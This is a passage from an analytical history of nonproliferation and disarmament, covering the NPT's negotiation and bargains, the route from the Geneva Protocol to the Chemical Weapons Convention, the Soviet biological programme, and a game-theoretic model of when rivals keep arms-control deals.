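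On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank. Western European countries already inspected one another through Euratom, their atomic energy community, and did not want IAEA inspections as well. Soviet officials replied that NATO members inspecting one another was no safeguard. In January 1968 the Soviet Union accepted an American compromise that let states make their agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

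American analysts thought Soviet motives had widened by then. Moscow had first wanted the treaty to restrain West Germany, but China's tests and the 1967 war in the Middle East had given it broader reasons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) includes a December 1967 warning from the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov that only a month or two remained for the treaty because the non-nuclear states were ganging up on both superpowers.

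The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and the 21 abstainers listed by the IAEA included France, India, Brazil and Argentina. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

### What each side promised

The table summarises the main articles, following the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

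| Article | Applies to | Promise or right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to get them | Keeping, improving and adding to their own |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons | Learning most of the skills and making the fissile material |
| III | Non-nuclear states; all exporters | To accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material; to export only under safeguards | No duty on the five to accept inspection |
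| IV | All members | The right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a duty to share it as fully as possible | Enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| V | Nuclear-weapon states above all | To share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals | Little in practice, since the idea died out |
| VI | All members | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Any deadline or target |
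| X | All members | The right to leave on three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" threaten supreme interests | Each state's own judgement of those events |

Articles I and II suited both superpowers, but other countries did more to shape the rest. Mexico proposed a separate article on disarmament, which became Article VI, and pressed for the right to peaceful technology. In December 1967, Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too, to show that inspections would not put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. But non-nuclear states failed to get a firm promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. Vorontsov objected that the American wording of such a promise would stop the Soviet Union from using them against West Germany, where American warheads were based.

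Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst noticed that the right to withdraw created a weakness. A member could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy" by building nuclear plants and stockpiling material under Article IV, then withdraw and quickly make a bomb.

Article IX fixed the list of five legal holders of nuclear weapons. Its cut-off date, 1 January 1967, had already passed when the superpowers published their identical drafts, so no other state could qualify by rushing to test. By contrast, France and China had time for a last series of tests before the comprehensive test ban. India, which first tested in 1974, could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, and South Africa had to scrap its bombs before joining. The list is very hard to change because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

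The treaty did not limit how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states could build after signing, so they did not have to finish building their arsenals first. But the superpowers did give up the freedom to give nuclear weapons to their allies. For the United States, this meant the end of the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which was already failing for other reasons.

### Pressure on allies and clients

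Washington had been warning West Germany for years. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister that if the Germans started a weapons programme, the United States might have to "haul out" its forces from Europe. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* concludes from the record of 1954 to 1969 that a promise of protection may not be enough to restrain an ally, and that its protector may also have to threaten to abandon it.

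West German leaders largely resented the treaty. An American diplomat quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* exaggerated in reporting that none of the several dozen leading figures in West German politics and government supported it. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, favoured the treaty and signed it within weeks of becoming chancellor in autumn 1969. The same history finds that nobody in the debate was seriously proposing a national bomb. American pressure therefore closed off an option that some German politicians wanted to keep, but did not stop an existing weapons programme.

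South Korea was trying to build a weapon. In July 1974 the American embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the means to make one, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). Seoul ratified the NPT in April 1975 but still planned to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant from France. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* suggested warning the Koreans that they could lose an American loan for their second power reactor over the plant. The credits at stake totalled $249 million, according to another memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

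Canada attached conditions to its own reactor sale. France was willing to lose the contract but would not be the first to cancel it. South Korean officials asked why Japan could buy a much larger French plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts the exchange. Seoul gave up the plant in January 1976. It continued some weapons work, and the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes later American threats to break the alliance.

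Article IV of the NPT allowed the Korean plant under safeguards, so the United States was enforcing a stricter rule than the one South Korea had signed, and it did not apply that rule to Japan.

The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons program twice. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and ran a Canadian research reactor much like the one that produced plutonium for India's bomb. In 1976, after signs of secret reprocessing, American officials obtained a promise to stop, and the next year they made Taiwan dismantle equipment and shut the reactor for a time. Military scientists quietly resumed the weapons work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and within weeks American officials forced Taiwan to close the reactor permanently.

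The treaty alone had not stopped either programme. It gave Washington a promise to invoke and inspectors who could look around, but dependence on American protection probably mattered more.

The Soviet Union also restrained its own allies. It cut off nuclear help to China in 1959, kept its Warsaw Pact allies from building nuclear weapons, and got North Korea to join the NPT in 1985 in return for a promise of power reactors. In 1977 Soviet satellites spotted South Africa preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari. The Soviets told the United States, and pressure from several governments, including the American and French, stopped the test.

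Neither superpower opposed proliferation consistently. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and Defence Secretary Harold Brown said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). Another contributor, Leopoldo Nuti, argues that Cold War strategy took priority over nonproliferation whenever the two conflicted.

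### The suppliers' club and the permanent treaty

India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT and called the device peaceful. Later that year a group of exporters published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods they would sell only under safeguards. France, a major exporter outside the treaty, had not taken part. So in 1975 the United States brought France, the Soviet Union and four other suppliers to private talks in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

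In its 1978 guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked members to be careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the members agreed to control goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. They also stopped most nuclear sales to states without nuclear weapons that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The guidelines are voluntary, but they closed a gap in the treaty.

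Many developing countries saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a breach of Article IV, since a few states that already had the technology were deciding in private who else could buy it. Their complaint grew stronger in 2008, when the group exempted India from its export rules at American urging. India had never signed the treaty, but it could now buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs.

The United States wanted the NPT to be permanent, but Italy and West Germany insisted on a limit. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, thought even 25 years was too long to give up a weapon his country might need.

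When the decision on extending the treaty came due in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states wanted to make it permanent. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred periodic renewal because it would give them regular leverage over disarmament. South Africa helped broker a compromise. The treaty became permanent on 11 May 1995 without a vote, and in return members adopted a stricter system of reviews, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

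China tested a bomb four days later. The non-nuclear states had given up their best bargaining tool in exchange for promises they could not enforce. The promised test ban opened for signature in 1996, but members have never concluded a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, another goal, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created.

### A cartel or a bargain

Some scholars see the NPT as a cartel, in which two strong states agreed to keep everyone else weak. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have built a formal model of such collusion. Much in the documents supports this view. In September 1966 Rusk told Gromyko that once the two governments agreed, they would be much better placed to influence the others. An American cable of April 1968 set out a plan for the General Assembly that included isolating "near-nuclear" states such as India, so that they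 would not sway other countries.

Others see the treaty as a bargain that most members wanted. Ireland, which had no prospect of getting nuclear weapons, had raised the idea at the United Nations in the late 1950s. In November 1965 the General Assembly put aside the superpowers' rival resolutions and adopted principles written by eight non-aligned states, by 93 votes to none. Burr's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* shows that the American and Soviet negotiators knew they needed the support of non-nuclear states. Washington tried to prevent Mexico's last amendments but only partly succeeded.

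The April 1968 cable supports both views. The same officials who wanted to isolate India expected an "overwhelming majority" of countries to back the treaty, because those countries had no prospect of making nuclear weapons and would be safer if their neighbours had none.

The cartel account explains more about the states that could have built a bomb. American intelligence in the mid-1960s thought as many as 15 countries had reasons to want one. West Germany and South Korea joined the treaty under pressure, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Neither account covers every case. Australian atomic officials were confident they could make a weapon at short notice, and Australia ratified only in 1973, after voters had elected a Labor government less worried about foreign threats. How much the treaty itself reduced the spread of nuclear weapons is a question for statistical studies.

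### The promise to disarm

Italian officials complained in 1968 of "second-class status", and Brazilian officials called the treaty an affront to their country's sovereignty. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told an American official that he could support the treaty if the superpowers froze their arsenals. They did not, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 39,000 when the treaty opened for signature to about 70,000 in 1986. The journalist Fred Kaplan thought Article VI was so loosely worded that it was "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously".

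The five nuclear-weapon states reply that Article VI requires them to negotiate but sets no deadline, and that it binds every member because it also mentions general and complete disarmament. They point out that the world's stockpile has fallen to about 12,000 warheads, and argue that the treaty protects non-nuclear states from one another whatever the five do. Since 2018, American officials have argued that disarmament must wait until the conflicts that make states want the weapons ease.

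Most of the reductions came from the end of the Cold War and from deals between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to credit Article VI with much. The legal reply has also weakened. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The same dispute continued throughout the NPT's 2026 review conference.

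### Why France and China waited until 1992

France and China refused both the 1963 test ban and the NPT. The test ban would have held back the arsenals they were still building, but the NPT would not have, and both countries could have joined it in 1968 as legal holders of nuclear weapons.

France and China objected largely to who had written the rules. President de Gaulle wanted to loosen the two Cold War blocs, and his defence minister, Pierre Messmer, said the treaty would make non-nuclear states more dependent on the nuclear powers. But France liked the result. It announced that it would behave as if it had signed, and its diplomats privately told the Soviets that they would encourage West Germany to join. China, which had no seat at the United Nations until 1971, denounced the treaty as a superpower plot.

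Staying out of the treaty also left France and China freer to export nuclear technology. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s, though neither sale was completed, and American officials believed that China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. That freedom was worth less by 1992, when the Cold War was over and Iraq's secret programme had embarrassed its suppliers. China also wanted to repair its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Both countries joined the treaty in 1992 while still planning more nuclear tests.

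The treaty offered France and China a permanent legal place among the nuclear powers and barely limited their arsenals, yet they took 24 years to join. Consolidation therefore explains their timing poorly. A rising power may refuse a limit that hardly affects it if its rivals wrote the terms.

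## The diplomatic record: from the gas warfare ban to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. At the end of the 1980s, the United States wanted a milder version of this for poison gas. It and the Soviet Union would each keep a small reserve until every other country able to make chemical weapons had given them up. The United States dropped the idea in May 1991, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which negotiators finished the following year, lets no country keep any. Governments had been trying to outlaw gas since 1899, and it is not obvious why they succeeded when they did.

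### A promise not to go first

Delegates to a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 agreed that their armies would not fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such a shell. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it mattered little. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders rather than shells and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers. By the end of the First World War both sides were firing gas shells routinely, and gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1 percent of military deaths.

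After World War I, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and army gas departments that wanted budgets told the public how terrible the next gas war would be. Their campaign frightened voters so much that they wanted gas banned. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and pushed through a ban on its use. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but diplomats reused its wording in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

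Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others joined the Protocol with reservations. Their promise not to use gas applied only towards other members, and it would lapse if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. This right to retaliate gave governments a reason to keep stockpiles of gas, since they could not credibly threaten retaliation without them.

The United States had proposed the ban at Geneva but did not join it. The chemical industry, veterans' groups and the army's gas service lobbied against the Protocol, and the Senate shelved it in 1926 without a vote. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would stop the country from "using gas against the next savage race" it fought and force it to use bayonets and shrapnel.

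Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan used gas in China. Many people expected far worse in Europe. During the Second World War, German factories made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that no Allied army had, and the Allies built up huge stocks of mustard gas. The Nazis murdered people with gas in extermination camps, but neither side adopted gas as a battlefield weapon in Europe.

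Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation, and it fits Europe well. German cities were vulnerable to Allied bombers, and German officials wrongly suspected that the Allies also had nerve agents. Price and Tannenwald accept that fear mattered but point to the Pacific, where the United States did not gas Japanese troops dug into caves, even though gas would have worked and Japan had little ability to retaliate. Japan could, however, have retaliated against China, an American ally, so the example is somewhat weaker than they suggest. Price and Tannenwald add that armies were badly prepared for gas warfare in 1939, partly because of moral and legal opposition between the wars.

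The United States finally ratified the Protocol in 1975. The last obstacle was a dispute over Vietnam, where American forces had used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale. Most other governments thought the Protocol forbade both. President Ford resolved the dispute by renouncing most first use of them in war as a matter of policy, without accepting that the Protocol required it. The United States gave up little by ratifying, since it still had a large stockpile of nerve agent and mustard and kept the right to retaliate.

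### Iraq and the Australia Group

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983 and tabun in 1984, the first known use of a nerve agent in battle. Many Iranian soldiers lacked proper protection, and Iran could not retaliate on a similar scale, so the fears that had restrained the armies of the 1940s hardly applied. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped gas on Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, and killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. United Nations investigators had confirmed Iraq's use of gas against Iran years earlier, but the Security Council never imposed sanctions for it.

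Until the last year of the war, Iraq denied using gas. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the practice by telling his questioners, "You are living on a civilized continent."

Much of the Iraqi programme had come from abroad. Western companies had sold Iraq precursors and equipment, often without knowing or asking what they were for. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to agree on which chemicals should need an export licence, and they have met ever since as the Australia Group. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no treaty, and its members apply the rules through their own laws. A speech published by the Washington Institute, a research organisation, describes it as a 20-nation group trying to keep precursors from states that seemed intent on acquiring chemical weapons. In March 1991, after the Gulf War, the White House (1991) announced wider American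 controls on chemicals, equipment and technical help, citing Saddam Hussein's use of gas on his own citizens.

These controls were nonproliferation and nothing more, and they did not touch the two largest arsenals.

### The return to production

The Geneva disarmament conference put chemical weapons on its agenda in 1968 but made little progress for years. In 1984 President Reagan's directive *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* ordered officials to propose a complete ban there, and to keep modernising American chemical weapons "until such time as these weapons are effectively banned". The draft treaty that Vice President George H. W. Bush presented in April would have let inspectors visit any military or government-owned site at short notice. Since the Soviet state owned nearly every factory and American chemical companies were private, this rule would have opened far more of the Soviet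 economy than of the American one. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, but it became the text that the conference worked from.

Modernising meant building binary munitions. An ordinary nerve-agent shell contains the finished agent, which can corrode the casing and leak. A binary shell carries two much less dangerous chemicals in separate canisters. When a gun fires the shell, the shock bursts the discs between the canisters and the spin mixes the liquids, which react to form the nerve agent on the way to the target. Troops can store and ship the canisters separately and put them together just before firing.

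The United States had made no lethal chemical weapons since 1969. Congress approved resuming production on the argument that the Soviet Union had kept building its stockpile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*, production resumed on 16 December 1987, less than a week after the communiqué from a summit where Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to negotiate a ban. The Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was shocked.

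Congress tied the destruction of old chemical weapons to the production of new ones. The Pentagon had to destroy its ageing stock by 1997, but under *50 USC 1521* the secretary of defence could postpone the work if binary weapons fell significantly behind schedule. This was a clear case of consolidation, since the country planned to scrap weapons it no longer wanted once it had their replacements.

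The plan was going badly by November 1989, when Pentagon staff drafted a *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 8,238 "agent tons", which measure the weight of the poison without its casing. The programme consisted of an $852 artillery shell, a $21,000 rocket warhead and a $65,000 bomb called Bigeye. Only the shell was in production. Commanders thought the bomb was the most important of the three because aircraft could carry it far behind enemy lines, but Congress had twice refused to fund its production and demanded more tests.

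### The superpowers settle their terms

The Soviet attitude to inspection had changed by then. In 1983 the Soviet Union had turned down an invitation to see how Americans destroyed chemical weapons at a site in Utah. In August 1987, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, its foreign minister accepted inspections on demand with no right of refusal, and that October foreign diplomats viewed Soviet munitions at the Shikhany military base.

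On 23 September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, agreeing to disclose their chemical weapons to each other. In the first stage, each would report the total weight of its chemical weapons, the names of the agents, the share already loaded in munitions, and the location of every storage site and factory, though it could temporarily withhold the location of sites containing about two per cent of its stock. Each would also let the other visit some of its sites. Detailed inventories and on-site inspections would follow. They exchanged the first set of figures on 29 December.

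Bush, now president, made an offer at the United Nations two days after the signing. The table shows how the American terms changed over the next three years.

| Date | How much the United States would keep | Condition for giving up the last of it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 (offer) | About 5,000 tons while a treaty was under negotiation; about 500 tons eight years after it took effect | Every state able to make chemical weapons has joined |
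| June 1990 (accord with the Soviet Union) | 5,000 tons by the end of 2002; 500 tons eight years after a global treaty took effect | A special conference finds that enough states have joined |
| May 1991 (statement) | Nothing, ten years after the treaty took effect | None |
| January 1993 (CWC) | Nothing, ten years after the treaty took effect, with extensions of up to five years | None |

In 1989 the United States offered to give up 80 per cent of its chemical weapons stockpile, and then 98 per cent. Government papers suggest that this was a smaller concession than it sounded. *Implications for Change in Chemical Warfare Deterrence Strategy* (1989) noted that 90 per cent of the old stock was no longer militarily useful. A companion paper, the *Chemical Weapons Demilitarization Concept Plan*, observed that the destruction already planned "fits well" with the president's proposals and could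 continue almost unchanged.

Secretary of State James Baker argued that the offer did require the United States to give something up. He said that if the country followed existing law and built its binary weapons, its stocks would be "vastly greater" than the 20 per cent Bush proposed to keep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*. The gap looks smaller in the Pentagon's own schedule, which called for about 6,600 tons of binary weapons by 2000, a third more than the interim limit of 5,000 tons.

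The same officials disagreed about what the remaining stock was for. The draft described chemical weapons as "a decisive weapon" at 5,000 tons but of "only marginal significance" at 500. It concluded that with 500 tons the United States would have to rely more on threats of nuclear or massive conventional retaliation, but could do so without changing its nuclear or conventional forces. According to the draft, a nuclear threat was unlikely to frighten smaller countries, and a warning of conventional bombing was preferable. A French study cited by the Los Angeles Times (1990) put the smallest militarily significant stockpile at 1,000 tons.

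A reserve of 500 tons would not have been much use in a large war. It was mainly useful as leverage over countries that had not yet joined the treaty, with some deterrent effect against a smaller enemy. Other negotiators saw the reserve as a privilege. In October 1989 the Christian Science Monitor's *US to Boost Toxic Arsenal* relayed a report that Bush also meant to keep producing chemical weapons after a treaty took effect, although the roughly 40 countries at the talks had agreed that all production should stop.

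Bush gave up the plan to keep producing chemical weapons. On 1 June 1990 he and Gorbachev signed an accord, published as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990). It committed both countries to stop production as soon as the accord took effect, without waiting for a global treaty. They would begin destroying their stocks by the end of 1992 and destroy half by the end of 1999, with inspectors permanently present at the destruction plants.

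The accord kept the reserve. Under an attached statement, members of a global treaty would hold a conference eight years into it to decide whether to eliminate the last stocks. Approval would require a majority that included every participating state that had publicly admitted owning chemical weapons by the end of 1991 and had joined the treaty promptly. When Bush made his offer, only the United States and the Soviet Union had admitted owning any, so the rule would in practice have given each of them a veto over its own disarmament.

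The accord never took legal effect because the two sides did not finish the inspection rules. Even so, the accord and a reluctant Congress led the United States to stop production before the Chemical Weapons Convention required it. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* reported the defence secretary's preparations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*, an opinion article, gave much of the credit to Congress, which it said had effectively stopped a major weapon for the first time.

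The reserve lasted until 13 May 1991. In a *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) promised to destroy the whole American stock within ten years of the convention's taking effect, regardless of which other countries had joined. He also promised to give up the right to retaliate with gas, which the United States had insisted on keeping when it ratified the Geneva Protocol. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Wiping the Slate Clean* blamed the reserve for some 20 months of delay in Geneva. Bush pointed to the Gulf War, which had just ended. American forces had not needed chemical weapons to beat an enemy that had them, and that must have made the reserve easier to abandon.

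The American record supports the consolidation argument only up to that point. Washington spent seven years trying to secure a modern chemical arsenal before accepting a ban, but when it accepted the ban it had only a shell, an unfinished rocket and a bomb that Congress would not buy, though it had secured its position in other weapons.

### New agents in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was also secretly modernising its chemical weapons. Its chemists developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok, including some in binary form, under a programme code-named Foliant. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on it, exposed the programme in the Moscow press in September 1992, weeks after negotiators had finished the text of the CWC. The authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and later dropped the case.

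Waller writes in *The chemical weapons coverup* that the Soviet Union designed Novichok agents to get around a future ban, and cites a leaked Pentagon report that they were technically legal because the convention's lists did not include their formulas. Waller was a commentator hostile to Russian arms control policy, and the legal claim is wrong, since the lists do not define what the convention prohibits. But the lists do determine which plants members must declare and open to routine inspection, so an unlisted chemical attracted less attention. Members added Novichok agents to the lists in 2019.

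The Soviet programme was probably meant for breakout rather than consolidation. A power that has consolidated wants its rivals to know what it has kept, but the Soviet Union disclosed its old chemical agents to other governments while hiding the new ones.

### What the convention requires

Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, broke the remaining deadlocks in March 1992 by presenting a complete compromise draft. The German chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner, turned the negotiators' work into a final text by August. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 countries signed within days.

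Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. This promise ends the right of retaliation on which the Geneva Protocol had relied, and members may not attach reservations to the convention's articles. They must also destroy their production plants or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use.

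The convention required states with chemical weapons to begin destroying them within two years of its taking effect and to finish within ten, by April 2007. They could ask for up to five more years. Both large holders missed even the extended deadline. Wyoming Public Media's *The world is officially 'free' of chemical weapons. Here's what that means* (2023) reported that the last declared stocks, in the United States, were destroyed in July 2023.

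The convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal in a waterworks tank but illegal in a mortar bomb. The drafters chose this rule over a list of banned poisons because armies could invent new ones and industry needs many of the old ones. The convention does list chemicals in three schedules, but these only determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical and who may trade in it. The first covers agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, the second covers less common precursors, and the third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene.

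Countries that stay out of the convention lose access to some of the trade in chemicals. Members may not sell them chemicals on the convention's first list and, since 2000, may not trade with them in chemicals on the second. Buyers in those countries must certify that chemicals on the third list are for peaceful use. Bush had proposed a trade penalty in 1991 to put pressure on other governments, but by 1997 it was putting pressure on the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the convention, and the United States ratified it on 25 April, four days before it took effect.

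The chemical industry had helped to defeat the Geneva Protocol in 1926, when its leaders thought war gases were good for business. By the 1980s war gases were a negligible part of its business and an embarrassment. In 1990 two American companies refused to sell the army a chemical it needed for binary shells. Companies worried that inspectors enforcing a ban might disrupt production or learn trade secrets, so they helped governments design the rules. In February 1989 American officials held a trial inspection at a private plant, and the Soviet Union and other countries then held their own.

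Some opponents thought the effort pointless. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* said that China, Iran and several Arab states might stay out and would keep making weapons. China and Iran joined in 1997. Egypt has never joined. It ties its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, a link several Arab governments made during the negotiations.

### Why governments could abolish gas

Many writers attribute the success to the weapon itself. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls chemical weapons unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, which made restraint easier. The American papers of 1989 partly support this view, but they also show the Joint Chiefs asking for more than 8,000 tons of new weapons and commanders pleading for the bomb. Price and Tannenwald point out that armies have judged gas useful on many occasions, and Iraq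 certainly did. The states best able to protect themselves from chemical weapons could give them up most easily, and those states owned most of them.

Price and Tannenwald think the stigma explains more. They call it a taboo and trace it to a series of accidents, in which each ban was justified by citing an earlier one that few had taken seriously. They compare the open defence of gas in the 1920s with Iraq's denials in the 1980s as evidence that the taboo has grown stronger. Price (2013) argued that the reaction to that year's gas attack in Syria had strengthened it further, since both sides denied responsibility.

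That way of reading denials makes the theory hard to disprove, because a government that obeys the taboo and one that breaks it and lies both count as evidence for the theory. The taboo also coexisted with enormous stockpiles for more than sixty years, so it cannot explain why abolition came in the 1990s. It does better at explaining why governments agreed to abolish the weapons, when a strictly military calculation could easily have ended with a cap of a few hundred tons each. Congress would not pay for the bomb, companies would not sell the ingredients, and other governments would not accept a chemical version of the NPT.

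The timing fits the third explanation, that the two largest holders had to come to terms first, but the case for it is weaker than the dates suggest. The talks had dragged on for two decades, and negotiators finished the treaty within three years of the first data exchange. Knowing roughly what the other side owned must have made it easier to sign. Yet the terms the superpowers had settled, with a reserve and a veto, held up the talks until Washington dropped those terms. The Cold War also ended in those years, which could have produced both the bilateral accord and the global treaty.

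The convention's effect on the American arsenal is easier to estimate than usual because the plans for a world without it survive. American law already required the destruction of the old stock, so the convention removed at most the 6,600 tons of binary weapons planned for 2000. Without the bomb, the real figure would probably have been lower. The Soviet Union had acknowledged 50,000 tons and had no such law. Its chief arms control negotiator said in 1989 that it would destroy any amount the two sides agreed on, "even 100%", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Chemical Arms Cuts*, but it had no money and few plants to do it.

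### The biological ban

Governments had already formally abolished biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014) describes the process in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the American Congress. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 and had the stocks destroyed in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The two superpowers then settled the final wording, removing the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

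At the end of 1971, with the treaty almost ready, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them run by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to try to make germs hardier and resistant to antibiotics. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The planned targets were in Europe and China, because the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

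The Soviet leaders' reasons for doing this are still unclear. American intelligence had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials ended the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it had not influenced the decision.

The United States saw little value in biological weapons, and people found them at least as repellent as gas. Neither fact restrained the Soviet Union, which saw more value in the weapons and expected no inspections. Nixon had also given up the American stock before negotiations began, so he had nothing to trade for inspections, whereas Bush still had a chemical stockpile and a production line when he dealt with Gorbachev. That difference may not have mattered much, because the Soviet Union of 1972 probably would not have admitted foreign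 inspectors whatever it was offered.

Gorbachev's record is a closer comparison, because he dealt with chemical and biological weapons in the same years. He opened chemical sites to foreign visitors, and his government exchanged stockpile figures with the Americans. Politburo papers prove that he also knew about the biological programme, but he denied it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. A senior Soviet scientist had defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme, and British and American officials raised it with the Soviets up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev was losing control of his country by then, and his generals lied to him, so his failure to close the programme may have been due more to his weakness than to the treaty. But he had agreed to inspection in the chemical talks, while the biological convention gave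 the Americans no right to demand it.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts into its military biological sites. Russian negotiators stalled over the details until the talks stopped in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

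## Formal models of when rivals agree to stop

The Soviet record on chemical and biological weapons suggests that inspection matters, but two cases cannot prove it. Political scientists have tried to make such arguments more rigorous with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeller writes down what each government wants, what it can see and what it can do, then works out which sets of choices would give no government a reason to change its own. This shows the conditions under which restraint would hold. Only documents or data can show whether a real government held back for the reasons in the model.

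### An arms race that repeats every year

In a simple model, two rivals decide each year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because they have spent money on new weapons that cancel out. A government that races in secret while its rival holds back gets 5, and the rival gets nothing. If they played for only one year, both would race, since racing earns more points whatever the other side does.

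Repetition gives them something to lose. Suppose each government holds back until it catches the other cheating, then races for ever. Let d be the weight a government puts on next year's points compared with this year's, so that d = 0.9 makes a point next year worth nine-tenths of a point now. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). If the rival needs k years to notice, a cheater collects 5 points a year for k years and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth [5(1 − d^k) + d^k]/(1 − d). Cheating fails to pay when

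d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For a government with d = 0.6, holding back is worth 7.5 points. Cheating is worth 6.5 if the rival notices after one year, so the government keeps the deal. If the rival takes two years to notice, cheating is worth 8.9, so the government breaks the deal even though its aims and the treaty are the same.

The table gives the lowest d at which the deal holds. In the last column, cheating yields 21 instead of 5. The higher payoff represents a weapon that would give the first government to build it a decisive lead.

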